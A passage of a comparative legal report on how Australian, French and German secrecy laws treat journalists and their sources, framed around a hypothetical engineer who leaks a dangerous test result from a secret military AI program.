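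Two offences matter most for officials and contractors. Section 122.1 forbids them to communicate *inherently harmful information*, and prosecutors need not prove that the disclosure hurt anyone. The term covers three kinds of material:

- information classified SECRET or TOP SECRET;
- anything that an Australian or foreign intelligence agency obtained or made in connection with its functions;
- information about the operations, capabilities, technologies, methods or sources of a law enforcement agency.

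Section 122.2 applies to any other information and contains a damage test. Prosecutors must show that the disclosure harmed Australia's interests or was likely to. Those interests include security, defence, criminal investigations, information that foreign governments gave in confidence, and the health or safety of the public.

Section 122.1 would apply to the engineer if officials had classified her test result as SECRET, or if her program belonged to an intelligence agency, regardless of how the result was marked. The maximum sentence rises from seven years to ten in four situations, including when the leaker held a security clearance for SECRET information or above. Almost everyone on a secret AI program would hold one, so she would probably risk ten years.

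| Section | Who can commit the offence | Conduct | Maximum penalty | Change proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122.1 | Officials and contractors | Communicating inherently harmful information | 7 years | A classification would no longer be enough |
| 122.2 | Officials and contractors | Communicating information that harms Australia's interests | 7 years | Minor changes to the definition of harm |
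| 122.3 | Officials and contractors | Either of the above in aggravated circumstances | 10 years | Fewer aggravating circumstances |
| 122.4 | Officials and contractors | Breaching a duty of non-disclosure in another law | 2 years | A new offence would replace it |
| 122.4A(1) | Anyone else | Communicating SECRET or TOP SECRET information, or causing certain harms by communicating | 5 years | 3 years, and a stricter damage test for security and defence |
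| 122.4A(2) | Anyone else | Receiving, keeping or copying such information | 2 years | Repeal |

The journalists' defence in section 122.5(6) protects people who work in the business of reporting news or presenting current affairs, if they reasonably believed that what they did was in the public interest. It also covers administrative staff who acted on the instructions of a journalist, editor or lawyer who held that belief. It does not cover naming intelligence officers or protected witnesses, or helping a foreign intelligence agency or military.

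A journalist relying on the defence must first point to some evidence for it, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The test is easier to meet than the one the Law Commission proposed for Britain, because the journalist can be wrong about the public interest as long as her belief was reasonable. No court appears to have ruled on the defence yet.

The defence also does not apply to the espionage offences, which are in a different part of the Code and carry up to life imprisonment. One of these offences, with a maximum of 25 years, requires only that the accused was reckless about harming national security and that the information became available to a foreign government or organisation, which happens whenever a story is published. Prosecutors have not used this offence against a journalist, but editors have reason to worry about its wording.

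### Why the Constitution offers less than the First Amendment

The Australian Constitution has no clause on free speech. In 1992 the High Court, the country's highest court, inferred a freedom of political communication from the sections that require parliament to be directly elected, because voters need information to choose properly. In *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997), the judges explained that this freedom limits the laws Parliament can make but gives nobody a personal right.

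When someone challenges a law, Australian judges ask whether it burdens political communication, whether its purpose is legitimate, and whether the burden is proportionate to that purpose. National security is a legitimate purpose, so whether a secrecy law is valid usually depends on proportionality. An Australian editor therefore cannot rely on anything like the American rule against prior restraint.

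*Comcare v Banerji* (2019) shows how little the implied freedom of political communication can protect an official. Michaela Banerji, a public servant in the immigration department, lost her job after she criticised the department on Twitter under a pseudonym. The High Court unanimously upheld the rules behind her dismissal, although her posts contained no classified information.

The freedom can sometimes invalidate blanket secrecy rules. In *Bennett v President, Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (2003), a Federal Court judge struck down a regulation that forbade public servants to disclose almost anything about official business. Part 5.6 would be harder to challenge because it targets more sensitive information and already contains a defence for journalists.

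### The raids of June 2019

On 4 June 2019, federal police searched the Canberra home of Annika Smethurst, a political journalist at News Corp. She had reported in 2018 that senior officials were discussing whether to let the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence agency, spy on Australians within Australia. The next day, police searched the Sydney offices of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), looking for the source of the "Afghan Files", a 2017 series by Dan Oakes and Sam Clark on possible unlawful killings by Australian special forces. Both investigations relied on older offences because the stories appeared before Part 5.6 took effect.

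In *Smethurst v Commissioner of Police* (2020), all seven High Court judges held that the warrant was invalid because it misstated the offence police were investigating. But the court refused, by four votes to three, to order police to destroy what they had copied from Smethurst's phone. The court did not need to decide whether the search had breached the implied freedom. Police announced in May 2020 that they would not charge her.

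A Federal Court judge dismissed the ABC's challenge in February 2020, including its argument that the warrant failed to respect the implied freedom and the protection of sources. Police then sent prosecutors a brief of evidence against Oakes. In October 2020 prosecutors decided that they had reasonable prospects of convicting him but that the public interest did not require a trial.

Neither journalist was prosecuted. Smethurst benefited from a badly drafted warrant and Oakes from a prosecutor's discretion, rather than from any rule protecting journalism. Peter Greste, a journalist who speaks for a campaign group, told senators that neither story had exposed anything that might genuinely damage national security, according to the Alliance for Journalists’ Freedom's *The AJF Speaks at the Senate Inquiry into Secrecy Legislation Reforms* (2026). After the raids, the Attorney-General directed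 prosecutors to obtain his consent before charging journalists with certain secrecy offences.

### What happened to the sources

Australian governments have been much more willing to prosecute sources. Four cases became well known, and in all four, no jury heard why the accused had acted.

Witness K is the name used in court for a former officer of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, which spies overseas. In 2004 the service bugged the cabinet offices of Timor-Leste, a small, poor neighbour that was negotiating with Australia over oil and gas under the sea between them. K complained to the official who oversees the intelligence agencies, then consulted Bernard Collaery, a lawyer the service had approved. Timor-Leste later used the bugging to challenge its treaty with Australia. In 2018 prosecutors charged both men with conspiring to reveal the service's secrets, under a law that required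 no proof of damage and had no public interest defence.

K pleaded guilty, so no court considered a defence, and in 2021 he received a three-month suspended sentence. Collaery contested the charges and spent four years in preliminary hearings, mostly about how much of his trial would be secret. A new Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, dropped the case in July 2022, so no court ruled on Collaery's defence either.

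David McBride, a military lawyer who had served in Afghanistan, gave the ABC the documents behind the Afghan Files. He first sought immunity under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, which protects officials who report wrongdoing through prescribed steps. He withdrew that claim in 2022, after the government moved to keep evidence from the court on security grounds. He then argued that his oath of service gave him a duty to act in the public interest, even against orders. In November 2023 the trial judge ruled that a soldier has no such duty and said he would tell the jury so. Two days later, McBride pleaded guilty to two counts of unlawful communication under the Defence Act and one of theft.

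In May 2024 the judge sentenced McBride to five years and eight months, with no parole for the first 27 months, and his appeal failed a year later. The sentence is five months longer than Reality Winner's in the United States and far longer than any in the British cases since 1989. McBride had mainly wanted to show that commanders were investigating soldiers too aggressively, but the ABC's reporters found evidence of killings. An official inquiry reported in 2020 that it had credible information about 39 unlawful killings.

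Richard Boyle's case matters to whistleblowers who need evidence, although it did not involve national security. Boyle worked for the Australian Taxation Office and objected to how aggressively it collected debts. He reported this internally in 2017, without success, and then spoke to journalists. Prosecutors focused on how he had gathered evidence, which included photographing taxpayers' records and recording conversations with colleagues. Boyle claimed immunity under the Public Interest Disclosure Act. South Australian courts held that the immunity covers making a report but not crimes committed while preparing it, and the High Court declined to hear his appeal.

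Boyle pleaded guilty to four charges and received a light sentence, a 12-month good behaviour bond, in August 2025. Under the ruling on preparation, the engineer could describe a dangerous test to an authorised official from memory, but if she copied the test logs as proof, she might commit an offence for which the Act gave her no immunity.

### The monitor's review of 2024

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) checks whether the country's security laws are still necessary and proportionate. The Monitor can see material of any classification and compel people to answer questions. Jake Blight, who took the post in November 2023, reviewed Part 5.6 and made 15 recommendations in June 2024.

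Blight's main objection was to basing a crime on a classification alone. Officials classify documents under a government policy, not a statute. The Parliamentary Library reports his conclusion that this policy "lacks the precision expected for criminal law". Under the Code, a marking counts only if officials applied it in accordance with the policy, and Blight found it uncertain when this is so. Some documents marked SECRET would not meet the legal test. Prosecutors would probably need evidence that disclosure could be expected to cause serious harm, which the offence was supposed to make unnecessary.

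Under this rule, an official cannot safely ignore a SECRET stamp that looks absurd, because she will learn only at trial whether it was valid. If her superiors stamped a document to hide a blunder, they have made it harder for her to speak, even though no judge or parliament approved their decision.

Blight also objected to the offence of receiving secrets. A reporter can commit it by receiving documents from a source, even before reading them or deciding whether to publish. In a statement on the government's response, Blight warned that excessive secrecy laws can have "a chilling effect on public interest journalism", though he accepted that some secrecy about intelligence and police operations is necessary.

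In November 2024 the government agreed, at least in principle, to most of the recommendations, including the two on classification and receiving. But it refused to narrow the strict offences for officials connected to certain intelligence agencies.

### The 2026 repeal bill

The Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill, which the government introduced on 1 April 2026, would repeal more than 300 secrecy provisions or remove criminal liability from them. In *Modernising Australia’s secrecy laws* (2026), Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, the bill's sponsor, put this at more than a third of all federal secrecy provisions. Most of these provisions are duties not to disclose information, and breaching them is a crime only because of section 122.4, so the total has little to do with defence or intelligence secrets.

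The changes to Part 5.6 matter more to the engineer. A SECRET stamp would no longer make her test result inherently harmful. If she worked for an ordinary science agency, prosecutors would have to prove that her disclosure had prejudiced, or was likely to prejudice, something like security or public safety. Prejudice is a low threshold, so this damage test might not protect her either. If she worked for an intelligence agency, she would gain almost nothing, because the bill does not adopt Blight's proposals to limit that category to covert intelligence work. If she held the highest clearance, she would still face up to ten years in prison.

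Journalists would gain more. Receiving or keeping a secret document would no longer be a crime for outsiders, and the maximum sentence for publishing one would fall from five years to three. Publishing something that harms security or defence would be a crime only if the damage was serious. Other grounds for prosecution would remain, such as prejudicing a criminal investigation or public safety.

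The bill would also replace section 122.4 with a new offence, again with a maximum of two years. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused:

- obtained the information by working for a federal body or providing services to one, paid or unpaid;
- used or communicated it to gain a benefit for someone, or to cause detriment to a federal body or anyone else;
- did so in a way that a reasonable person would call improper.

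The government designed this offence after a partner at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers allegedly shared confidential tax plans with clients, but its wording could also apply to other people, such as whistleblowers. Whistleblowers who expose an agency usually expect to embarrass it, and prosecutors might call that embarrassment a detriment. Their best argument would be that exposing a danger is not improper, but the bill does not define "improper".

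The Law Council of Australia, the national lawyers' body, asked in *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026* (2026) for guidance on what "improper" means and for a public interest exception that extends beyond journalists. It was also concerned about volunteers who advise the government informally. Blight and an earlier law reform commission had both recommended tying any such offence to harm to essential public interests, but the government did not do so. The opposition let the bill through the lower house, but Leeser complained in *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026* (2026) of choices that "no independent reviewer recommended".

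Another dispute concerns the Attorney-General's consent to prosecutions. Every prosecution under Part 5.6 already requires this consent, and the 2019 direction requires it for journalists charged under some other laws. The bill would put the direction's requirement into statute and extend it to nearly all federal secrecy offences. It would cover journalists and the administrative staff of news organisations but not their sources. Police could still arrest and charge a journalist before the Attorney-General had decided, and the government could exempt offences from the requirement by regulation.

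Greste argued that people would see any decision by a politician as political, and he wanted an exemption for journalists instead. He also objected that the existing defence makes the accused produce evidence. The Human Rights Law Centre and other groups had earlier called the consent rule "better than nothing", which seems about right. The public reaction to the 2019 raids suggests that a minister may refuse consent for fear of an outcry, but the minister belongs to the government that the story may have embarrassed.

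The bill would not have protected McBride, as the Alliance for Journalists' Freedom pointed out, because he was convicted of theft and of offences under the Defence Act. It also contains no public interest defence for sources. The government consulted on whistleblower reform in 2025 but had not introduced a law when the Parliamentary Library wrote its briefing.

A Senate committee reported on 19 June 2026, and its government members recommended passing the bill unchanged. On 7 July the bill was still waiting for debate in the Senate, and it does not appear to have passed since. The old section 122.4 expires on 29 December 2026. Parliament has already postponed that date at least twice, most recently by six months through the *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Sunsetting Provision) Act 2026*. If the section expires before the bill passes, officials who breach the duties that depend on it will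 no longer commit that crime, though they can still lose their jobs. The offences that threaten the engineer have no expiry date, so a SECRET stamp would still be enough to bring her within section 122.1.

### Defence security zones

While the repeal bill waited, Parliament quickly passed a law creating new offences. The government introduced the Defence Legislation Amendment (Accelerating Capability and Protecting Bases) Bill on 27 October 2026, and the House of Representatives agreed to it two days later. The Senate passed it on 19 November with nine votes against, according to The Point's *Controversial Defence Bill passes the Senate amid crossbench fury* (2026), and returned it to the House to approve amendments. By 2 December the Department of Defence was calling it an Act. It takes effect on 1 April 2027 unless the government starts it sooner, according to Independent Australia's *More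 fool you*.

The Act lets the defence minister declare a *defence security zone*, an area that people may not enter or photograph without permission. Issa and Remeikis (2026), in *Labor’s ‘heinous’ defence laws passed*, a highly critical account that quotes the bill by section, describe four types:

| Type | Where it can apply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any land, sea or airspace, or any building or part of one |
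| Temporary or mobile | Wherever defence personnel or equipment are located or moving, such as a convoy |
| Emergency | Anywhere the minister is satisfied that an emergency exists or is likely; lasts 72 hours but can be extended |
| Special | Pine Gap, a joint Australian and American intelligence base, and other zones the minister selects; carries heavier penalties |

The minister can delegate emergency declarations to senior officials and military officers. The Department of Defence's *On the Record Statement* (2026) stresses that a zone must be reasonably necessary for defence security and no larger than that purpose requires.

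Two critiques of the bill predate its final amendments. The Point's *Six things in the Government’s new Defence Capability Bill* (2026), published by a think tank, found 37 offences that appeared to carry prison terms of 12 months to 15 years. For many of them, including some on photography, prosecutors would not have to prove that the accused knew they were in a zone. *Labor’s insane Defence bill could jail you seven years* (Remeikis, 2026) reported maximum sentences of seven years for photographing or sketching a special zone and two years for posting a picture of a protected convoy. Remeikis added that the journalists' defence would not apply.

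A 1952 law, which the Act will repeal, already set the same seven-year maximum sentence for entering or photographing Pine Gap without permission. The Act makes it easier to give similar protection to other places, including moving ones. In *Rushed Defence Bill Threatens Peaceful Protest, Press Freedom, and Civil Liberties*, the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties (NSWCCL) objected that people could go to prison even if they had no malicious intent and did no actual harm to security.

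The Act does not mention data centres, but a minister could declare one a zone, because a zone can be a single building or part of one. Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, warned of "commercially-operated US-owned Pine Gaps in suburbs across Australia". That overstates the risk if it means any data centre, since the minister must show a need to protect defence personnel, equipment or operations. A centre that trains models for ordinary customers should not qualify, but one that runs a military AI program almost certainly could, even if a private company owns it. If the minister declared it a zone, a reporter who photographed the building to show that the program existed could face prison, whereas the equivalent offence in Britain is minor.

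The government and its critics also disagree about whether zones can be secret. The Point warned that officials might not list some of them. The Department of Defence replied that zones cannot be secret, because the minister must either make a public legal instrument or, in an emergency, publicise the zone as soon as practicable. That reply does not cover a second power in the Act, the *capability declaration*, which lets the minister or a senior official exempt a weapons test or similar activity from specified state or federal laws. Issa and Remeikis point out that a temporary capability declaration can stay off the public register. If officials tested a military AI system under an unregistered declaration, outsiders might know that a building was closed to them but not that a test had taken place or which safety laws no longer applied to the test.

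The Department of Defence also argued that the Act targets unauthorised access, not lawful protest, and that its criteria are stricter than those of the 1952 law. It pointed to oversight by the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, who can investigate complaints and must be told when security officials use coercive powers. The department said it had consulted the public in 2023, but the public had three business days to make submissions on the bill itself. The committee that examined the bill heard only from government departments and the defence industry.

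## How does France pursue journalists over defence secrets?

French law makes it a crime to publish a defence secret, and unlike Australian law it gives journalists no public interest defence. Their sources have none either. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a disclosure did any damage. An official or contractor who leaks a secret faces up to seven years in prison, and a journalist who publishes it faces up to five. Neither of the two best-known recent investigations of journalists has led to a reporter's trial, but one is open again after a judge closed it.

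### What the Penal Code punishes

The French term for classified information is *secret de la défense nationale*. Each minister decides what to classify in his or her own field, under the prime minister's rules. Since 2021, France has had two levels of classification, according to the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN, 2021). *Secret* covers information whose disclosure could harm defence and national security, and *Très Secret* covers information whose disclosure would have exceptionally grave consequences. A new classified document must normally carry an expiry date less than 50 years away.

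Article 413-9 of the Penal Code allows officials to classify only information whose disclosure could harm national defence or lead someone to a defence secret. Prosecutors do not have to prove the harm at trial. Ministries have not always applied the limit on classification consistently. In the 2000s, the member of parliament Glavany told the prime minister in *Question écrite n° 93831* that ministries needed to harmonise their practice. The two articles after 413-9 set the penalties for leaks, and article 411-6 covers espionage.

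| Article | Who can commit the offence | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 413-10 | Holders of a secret | Deliberately disclosing, copying or destroying it | 7 years and €100,000 |
| 413-10 | Holders of a secret | The same through carelessness | 3 years and €45,000 |
| 413-11 | Anyone else | Obtaining, reading, copying or publishing it | 5 years and €75,000 |
| 411-6 | Anyone | Giving a foreign power information that could harm the nation's fundamental interests | 15 years and €225,000 |

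A holder is anyone who has the secret because of a position, a profession or an assignment, so the engineer would count even if a private company employed her. If officials had classified her test result, she would risk seven years in prison for giving it to a newspaper. The national whistleblower law would not help her because it excludes defence secrets. The reporter could commit an offence simply by reading the document. Both could cite European human rights standards in court, but the Code itself contains nothing for them to rely on.

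### How a judge asks to see a secret

French judges do not normally hold security clearances. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law, pointed out in 2007 that a judge who came across a classified document had no clear rules to follow. According to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, this left judges at risk of breaching article 413-10 themselves.

A judge who needs a classified file must therefore ask the minister responsible to declassify it. The minister must consult the Commission du secret de la défense nationale, an independent body of three senior judges and two members of parliament. The commission can read the file, and normally has two months to advise full release, partial release or refusal. It weighs the needs of justice and the rights of the accused against France's defence capability, its international commitments and the safety of its personnel.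 According to Vie publique, the government's public information service, the commission's task is to ensure that information stays classified only because defence requires it. The commission publishes its opinion. The chairs of certain parliamentary committees can start the same procedure.

The minister then decides, and may ignore the advice. The reasoning is that the government, not a court, is accountable for national security. Publishing the opinion makes an unjustified refusal embarrassing but cannot force the minister to release anything. When judges investigating suspected bribes in a sale of frigates to Taiwan asked for customs files, successive finance ministers refused, and the case ended in 2008 without a trial.

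This procedure could hurt the engineer at her own trial. French criminal courts can review whether an official decision was lawful, so she could argue that her superiors classified the test result only to hide a blunder. But the judge could not read the document to check unless a minister from the same government agreed.

### The 2010 law and its exception

A January 2010 law added source protection to France's 1881 press law. Investigators may breach that protection, directly or indirectly, only if an "overriding requirement in the public interest" justifies the breach and the measure is strictly necessary and proportionate. In a criminal case, a judge considers how serious the offence is, how important the information is and whether investigators could manage without it. Nobody may ever force a journalist to name a source. A magistrate must be present when investigators search a journalist's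 home or office. The journalist can object to the seizure of any item, and a judge then decides whether investigators may use it.

The exception weakens the protection because the law does not say what counts as overriding. In 2016, Parliament tried to restrict the exception to certain serious offences. The Constitutional Council struck the reform down, finding that it gave too little weight to privacy and the nation's fundamental interests, among other things.

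In a 2026 commercial dispute, courts in Paris and Reims applied the same law differently to a company's search for a news site's sources. The site, *L'Informé*, had quoted anonymous franchisees of Meilleurtaux, a mortgage broker, complaining about higher fees. The company suspected one franchisee and asked a Paris court to let it search his messages for words such as "journalist" and "press". The court refused, and the Court of Appeal agreed in October, calling the search disproportionate. But the Reims court, where Meilleurtaux had also applied, let a bailiff search the franchisee's work and personal devices, including his Signal messages, and ordered the franchisee to hand over his passwords, according to *Presse : le secret des sources est en danger* (2026). The bailiff seized the data on 20 November. Satellifacts' *Secret des sources* (2026) reported that journalists' societies at 36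 outlets called the decision an unacceptable attack on source secrecy.

No defence secret was involved, but a judge who would allow such a search over franchise fees would probably allow one over a classified test. The Reims order also covered the suspected source's devices but not the reporter's.

### The Yemen papers

In April 2019 the investigative news site Disclose and several partners, including Radio France, published a classified French military intelligence report on Saudi Arabia's and the United Arab Emirates' use of French, British and American weapons in the Yemen war. French ministers had said that, as far as they knew, French weapons were not being used in offensive operations. The report recorded that Yemeni civilians were within range of howitzers and that French-made tanks were being used in the war.

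The domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, summoned Disclose's two founders and a Radio France reporter in May. The Intercept's *France takes unprecedented action against reporters who published secret government document* (2019) describes the case as unprecedented. Media Defence, an organisation that helps journalists with legal costs, reports in *Ariane Lavrilleux* that the investigation ended after about a year because investigators lacked substantive evidence.

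In December 2020 Disclose published a secret memo on the government's plan to resist closer democratic control of arms sales. Two months later, prosecutors asked the DGSI to open another investigation. The memo is closer to the engineer's situation than the Yemen report is, because it concerned what the government wanted to keep out of parliament's reach.

### The Egypt Papers

In November 2021 Disclose published the *Egypt Papers*, a series based on hundreds of classified documents. The most serious allegation concerned Operation Sirli, an intelligence mission that France began in Egypt in 2016 to help fight terrorism. According to Disclose, Egypt used the intelligence to bomb suspected smugglers near the Libyan border, and French forces were involved in at least 19 strikes on civilians between 2016 and 2018. Disclose also said the French government had never told parliament's defence and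 intelligence committees about the operation.

The Armed Forces Ministry filed a criminal complaint within days, concerned that the documents could help identify a protected agent. Disclose replied that it had removed identifying details and had told the authorities five days before publication so that they could take precautions.

In July 2022 the Paris prosecutor opened a formal investigation. Two anti-terrorism judges led it and the DGSI carried it out. Ariane Lavrilleux was one of four journalists who wrote the series. According to Media Defence, DGSI officers followed her, tracked her phone's location in real time, examined her bank accounts and watched Disclose's offices. At 6 a.m. on 19 September 2023 they arrived at her home in Marseille and searched it for ten hours, taking her computer, phones and USB sticks. They held her for 39 hours.

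Lavrilleux left custody without being charged. In January 2025, two investigating judges from the Paris court's anti-terrorism section questioned her for three hours, according to Disclose's *Freedom to inform vs. defence secrecy*. They made her an *assisted witness*, a status for someone who is linked to an offence by some evidence but has not been formally charged. An assisted witness cannot be sent to trial unless a judge later changes that status.

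On 9 October 2025 the investigating judge dropped the case against Lavrilleux and recognised the public interest of the reporting. Disclose's editor, Mathias Destal, called the decision the first French ruling to put the right to information above defence secrecy. It protected her roughly as a public interest defence would have, although parliament had never enacted one.

The judge nevertheless sent the alleged source, a military engineer, for trial the same day on a charge of leaking defence secrets, according to AFP's *France to try soldier accused of leaking military secrets to journalist* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for the lesser charge of breaching professional confidentiality, which carries a maximum of one year in prison rather than seven, and they appealed against the decision. The engineer denies wrongdoing, and his lawyer said the accusation rested on the mere "probability" of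 a leak. His trial was due in May 2026, but no verdict appears to have been announced.

In late October 2025 the prosecution appealed the ruling in Lavrilleux's favour, although Paris prosecutors had originally asked the judge to drop the case against her for lack of evidence. The prosecution said the Court of Appeal needed to settle the balance between press freedom and defence secrecy. According to Disclose (2026), a prosecutor asked that court in May 2026 to reopen the investigation, have Lavrilleux charged, summon her colleagues and order the removal of the articles and of a television documentary about them. Disclose attributed these requests to the Justice Ministry. French prosecutors answer to the justice minister, but since 2013 the law has barred the minister from instructing them in individual cases.

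Media Defence's *Paris Court of Appeals reopens Ariane Lavrilleux’s case* reports that the Court of Appeal, which was due to rule on 8 July, ordered a new investigation. Lavrilleux could now be charged, and the other contributors could be questioned. In September, Disclose's *Rapport d’impact 2025* (2026) described its whole newsroom as the target. No judge appears to have charged Lavrilleux since.

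### Is the state looking for the leaker or the reporter?

The government argues that a state must protect its operations and agents, and that it cannot find a leaker without investigating the leak. Sibeth Ndiaye, then the government's spokeswoman, said in May 2019 that journalists were subject to the law like anyone else. The argument has some merit. Hundreds of secret documents had left the armed forces, and even a careful editor may not recognise the detail that exposes an agent. Police might also be unable to find the leaker without looking at the journalist's contacts.

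Journalists reply that a summons does harm even if it never leads to a conviction. An officer who reads that the DGSI tracked a reporter's phone will hesitate to call her. When the Committee to Protect Journalists demanded Lavrilleux's release, it warned in *French investigative journalist Ariane Lavrilleux* that questioning reporters about sources "could have a chilling effect on defense reporting". Lavrilleux called the reopened case a "renewed hunt for our sources", meant to intimidate anyone who wants to publish on military matters.

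Nobody has counted the sources who stayed silent, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the prosecutor's requests of May 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that the state is only pursuing the leaker. Investigators had identified a suspect in 2023, and neither charging Lavrilleux nor removing five-year-old articles would help convict that suspect.

Campaigners have asked for a clearer law. In January 2025 RSF's *Garantir la protection du secret des sources journalistiques*, a letter to the prime minister and four other ministers, cited Lavrilleux's summons and called for guaranteed protection for the secrecy of journalists' sources. More than 100 organisations supported the campaign. The prime minister's office met some of them the next month but promised no reform.

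### Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act is a European Union regulation, so it binds French authorities without a national law to implement it. Most of it has applied since August 2025. Article 4 forbids member states from forcing journalists to reveal their sources, and from detaining, searching or surveilling them to identify a source. It also restricts the use of spyware on their devices.

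While governments were negotiating the European Media Freedom Act in 2023, France pressed for a broad exception, a clause stating that Article 4 did not affect member states' responsibility for national security. The governments included such a clause in their common position that June. Journalists' organisations objected that any government could escape the article's ban by describing a leak as a security matter. The European Parliament opposed the clause, and the negotiators left it out of the final text.

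What remains is a set of conditions. Authorities may still detain or search a journalist to find a source if:

- national or EU law provides for the measure;
- it respects the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights;
- an overriding reason of public interest justifies it in the particular case, and it is proportionate;
- a judge or another independent authority approves it beforehand, or soon afterwards in an urgent case.

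These conditions resemble those in the French law of 2010, which also requires an "overriding" interest without defining it. The main improvement may be that they require independent approval. French prosecutors can authorise some measures on their own, such as short-term phone tracking, and their link to the justice minister makes it doubtful that they count as independent.

Spyware may be used only if the offence is also serious enough and no milder measure would be sufficient. An offence can count as serious enough if its maximum sentence is at least five years. Publishing a defence secret would count, because Article 413-11 sets a maximum of five years.

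The dispute over national security is not fully settled. Article 4 still says that member states' responsibilities under the EU treaties are respected, and these include sole responsibility for national security. A French government could argue that this leaves surveillance by its intelligence services outside the Act. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but it does not appear to have decided how far that ruling applies to Article 4.

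The police searched Lavrilleux's home almost two years before Article 4 applied. Any new search or surveillance in the reopened case would have to comply with it, which could give French judges an early chance to decide what "overriding" means for a defence secret. A strict reading would help the engineer less, because Article 4 protects journalists and people close to them, and investigators could still identify her from the program's access logs.

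## Why have German treason investigations of journalists failed?

The two best-known treason investigations of journalists in postwar Germany, against the magazine *Der Spiegel* in 1962 and the website Netzpolitik in 2015, both ended without a trial. German treason law applies to journalists, but these cases failed because the authorities could not establish every element of the offence, and in 2015 the justice minister also intervened.

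Prosecutors can no longer charge a journalist merely for receiving and publishing an ordinary official secret, but publishing a state secret still carries up to five years in prison, or ten in especially serious cases. The journalist's source has no general public interest defence and faces up to five years for leaking an official secret or ten for a state secret, but in both cases prosecutors must prove that the leak endangered a specified interest.

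### What counts as a state secret?

Under section 93 of the *Criminal Code*, a state secret is something that only a limited number of people can access and that must stay hidden from foreign powers, to prevent a risk of serious detriment to Germany's external security. The main offences are these:

| Section | Who can commit the offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
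| 94, treason | Anyone | Disclosure to a foreign power, or to others in order to harm Germany or benefit a foreign power; risk of serious detriment to external security | 15 years; life in especially serious cases |
| 95, revealing state secrets | Anyone | Disclosure of a state secret that officials kept secret; the same risk | 5 years; 10 in especially serious cases |
| 353b(1), breach of official secrecy | Officials and people formally bound to public service duties | Danger to important public interests | 5 years |
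| 353b(2), breach of a special duty of secrecy | Others whom an official body has formally bound to secrecy | Danger to important public interests | 3 years |

German courts decide whether information is a state secret by looking at its content rather than its marking. A classification stamp therefore does not make a harmless document a state secret, although in Australia it can make one "inherently harmful information". But a journalist has to guess what a court will later decide. Green members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, called the definition of a state secret boundless in a 2016 motion (Ströbele, Rößner and colleagues, *Lehren aus den Ermittlungen hinsichtlich Landesverrats*).

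Under Section 93, facts are also not state secrets if they violate the "free democratic basic order", or if they violate arms control agreements and Germany hides them from its treaty partners. The arms control exclusion would fit the case of Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*. In 1931 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison over an article about Germany's secret military aviation, which violated the Treaty of Versailles.

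The exclusion has limits. Anyone who gives an illegal secret to a foreign power faces the penalty for treason. A court can also convict a person who wrongly believed that a state secret was illegal, if she was to blame for the mistake or chose an unsuitable way to stop the supposed violation. Going public is normally unsuitable unless she first asked a member of the Bundestag for help. An official must also have asked her superior for help first.

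A dangerous test result is not illegal in this sense. The engineer could argue that hiding it from parliament violated the basic order, but a court might consider one withheld document too minor. Her better argument may be that a danger to the German public is not a secret about *external* security. If a court accepted this, she would face section 353b, which has a weak damage test. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Pressefreiheit im Straf- und Strafprozessrecht* (2010), the federal government's bill for a later press reform, explained that telling a journalist a secret will usually endanger public interests. Prosecutors also need authorisation, in federal cases normally from the ministry concerned, so the ministry that hid the test might decide whether they could charge her.

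### The Spiegel affair

In its issue of 10 October 1962, *Der Spiegel* published a cover story titled "Bedingt abwehrbereit", roughly "conditionally ready for defence". Drawing on the results of a NATO exercise, the article concluded that the West German armed forces were not fully prepared for an attack. It opposed giving them nuclear weapons, which the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, favoured.

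Federal prosecutors opened a treason investigation within about a day. They asked the Defence Ministry, which the article criticised, whether the article contained secrets, and the investigating judge relied on the ministry's expert opinion. Police raided the magazine's Hamburg offices on the evening of 26 October. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Spiegel-decision* (1966), they locked and sealed all the offices there and made the staff leave, although about ten employees were able to finish the next issue. The search lasted until 25 November.

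The publisher, Rudolf Augstein, spent 103 days in custody. Police arrested the deputy editor, Conrad Ahlers, on holiday in Spain after Strauß telephoned the German military attaché in Madrid. Strauß at first denied any part in the affair. After his role became known, the ministers of the Free Democrats, the junior coalition party, resigned in November, which brought down the cabinet. Strauß lost his post, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had to promise to retire the following year.

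The criminal case continued after the crisis ended. Prosecutors indicted Augstein, Ahlers and an army colonel in October 1964, but in May 1965 the Federal Court of Justice refused to put the two journalists on trial. The court thought they might well have published facts that needed to be kept secret, but it saw no way to prove that they had knowingly accepted that risk. The case against them therefore failed for lack of evidence of intent, not on press freedom grounds.

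*Der Spiegel* also challenged the search in the Constitutional Court but lost. The judges split four to four, and the court cannot find a violation on a tied vote.

Four judges thought the investigating judge had wrongly treated journalists like spies. They refused to apply the *mosaic theory* to the press. Under this theory, combining public facts can create a new state secret, and combining facts is much of what reporters do. They also argued that exposing a fundamental weakness in the country's defences might matter more in the long run than keeping it secret, because public reaction normally pushes the authorities to fix it. The other four replied that 24 of the 41 suspect passages had probably not been published before, so the suspicion did not depend on the mosaic theory.

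The argument about weaknesses is much like the one the engineer would want to make, but only half the judges accepted it. The court did agree that press freedom includes some protection for confidential sources, and that judges applying treason law must weigh the danger of a publication against the public's need to know about important events, including in defence.

In 1968, the West German parliament separated the offence of revealing a state secret from treason. A journalist who publishes a secret to inform the public now falls under section 95 (revealing state secrets) instead of section 94 (treason), unless prosecutors can show that she meant to harm Germany or help a foreign power.

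### Cicero and the reform of 2012

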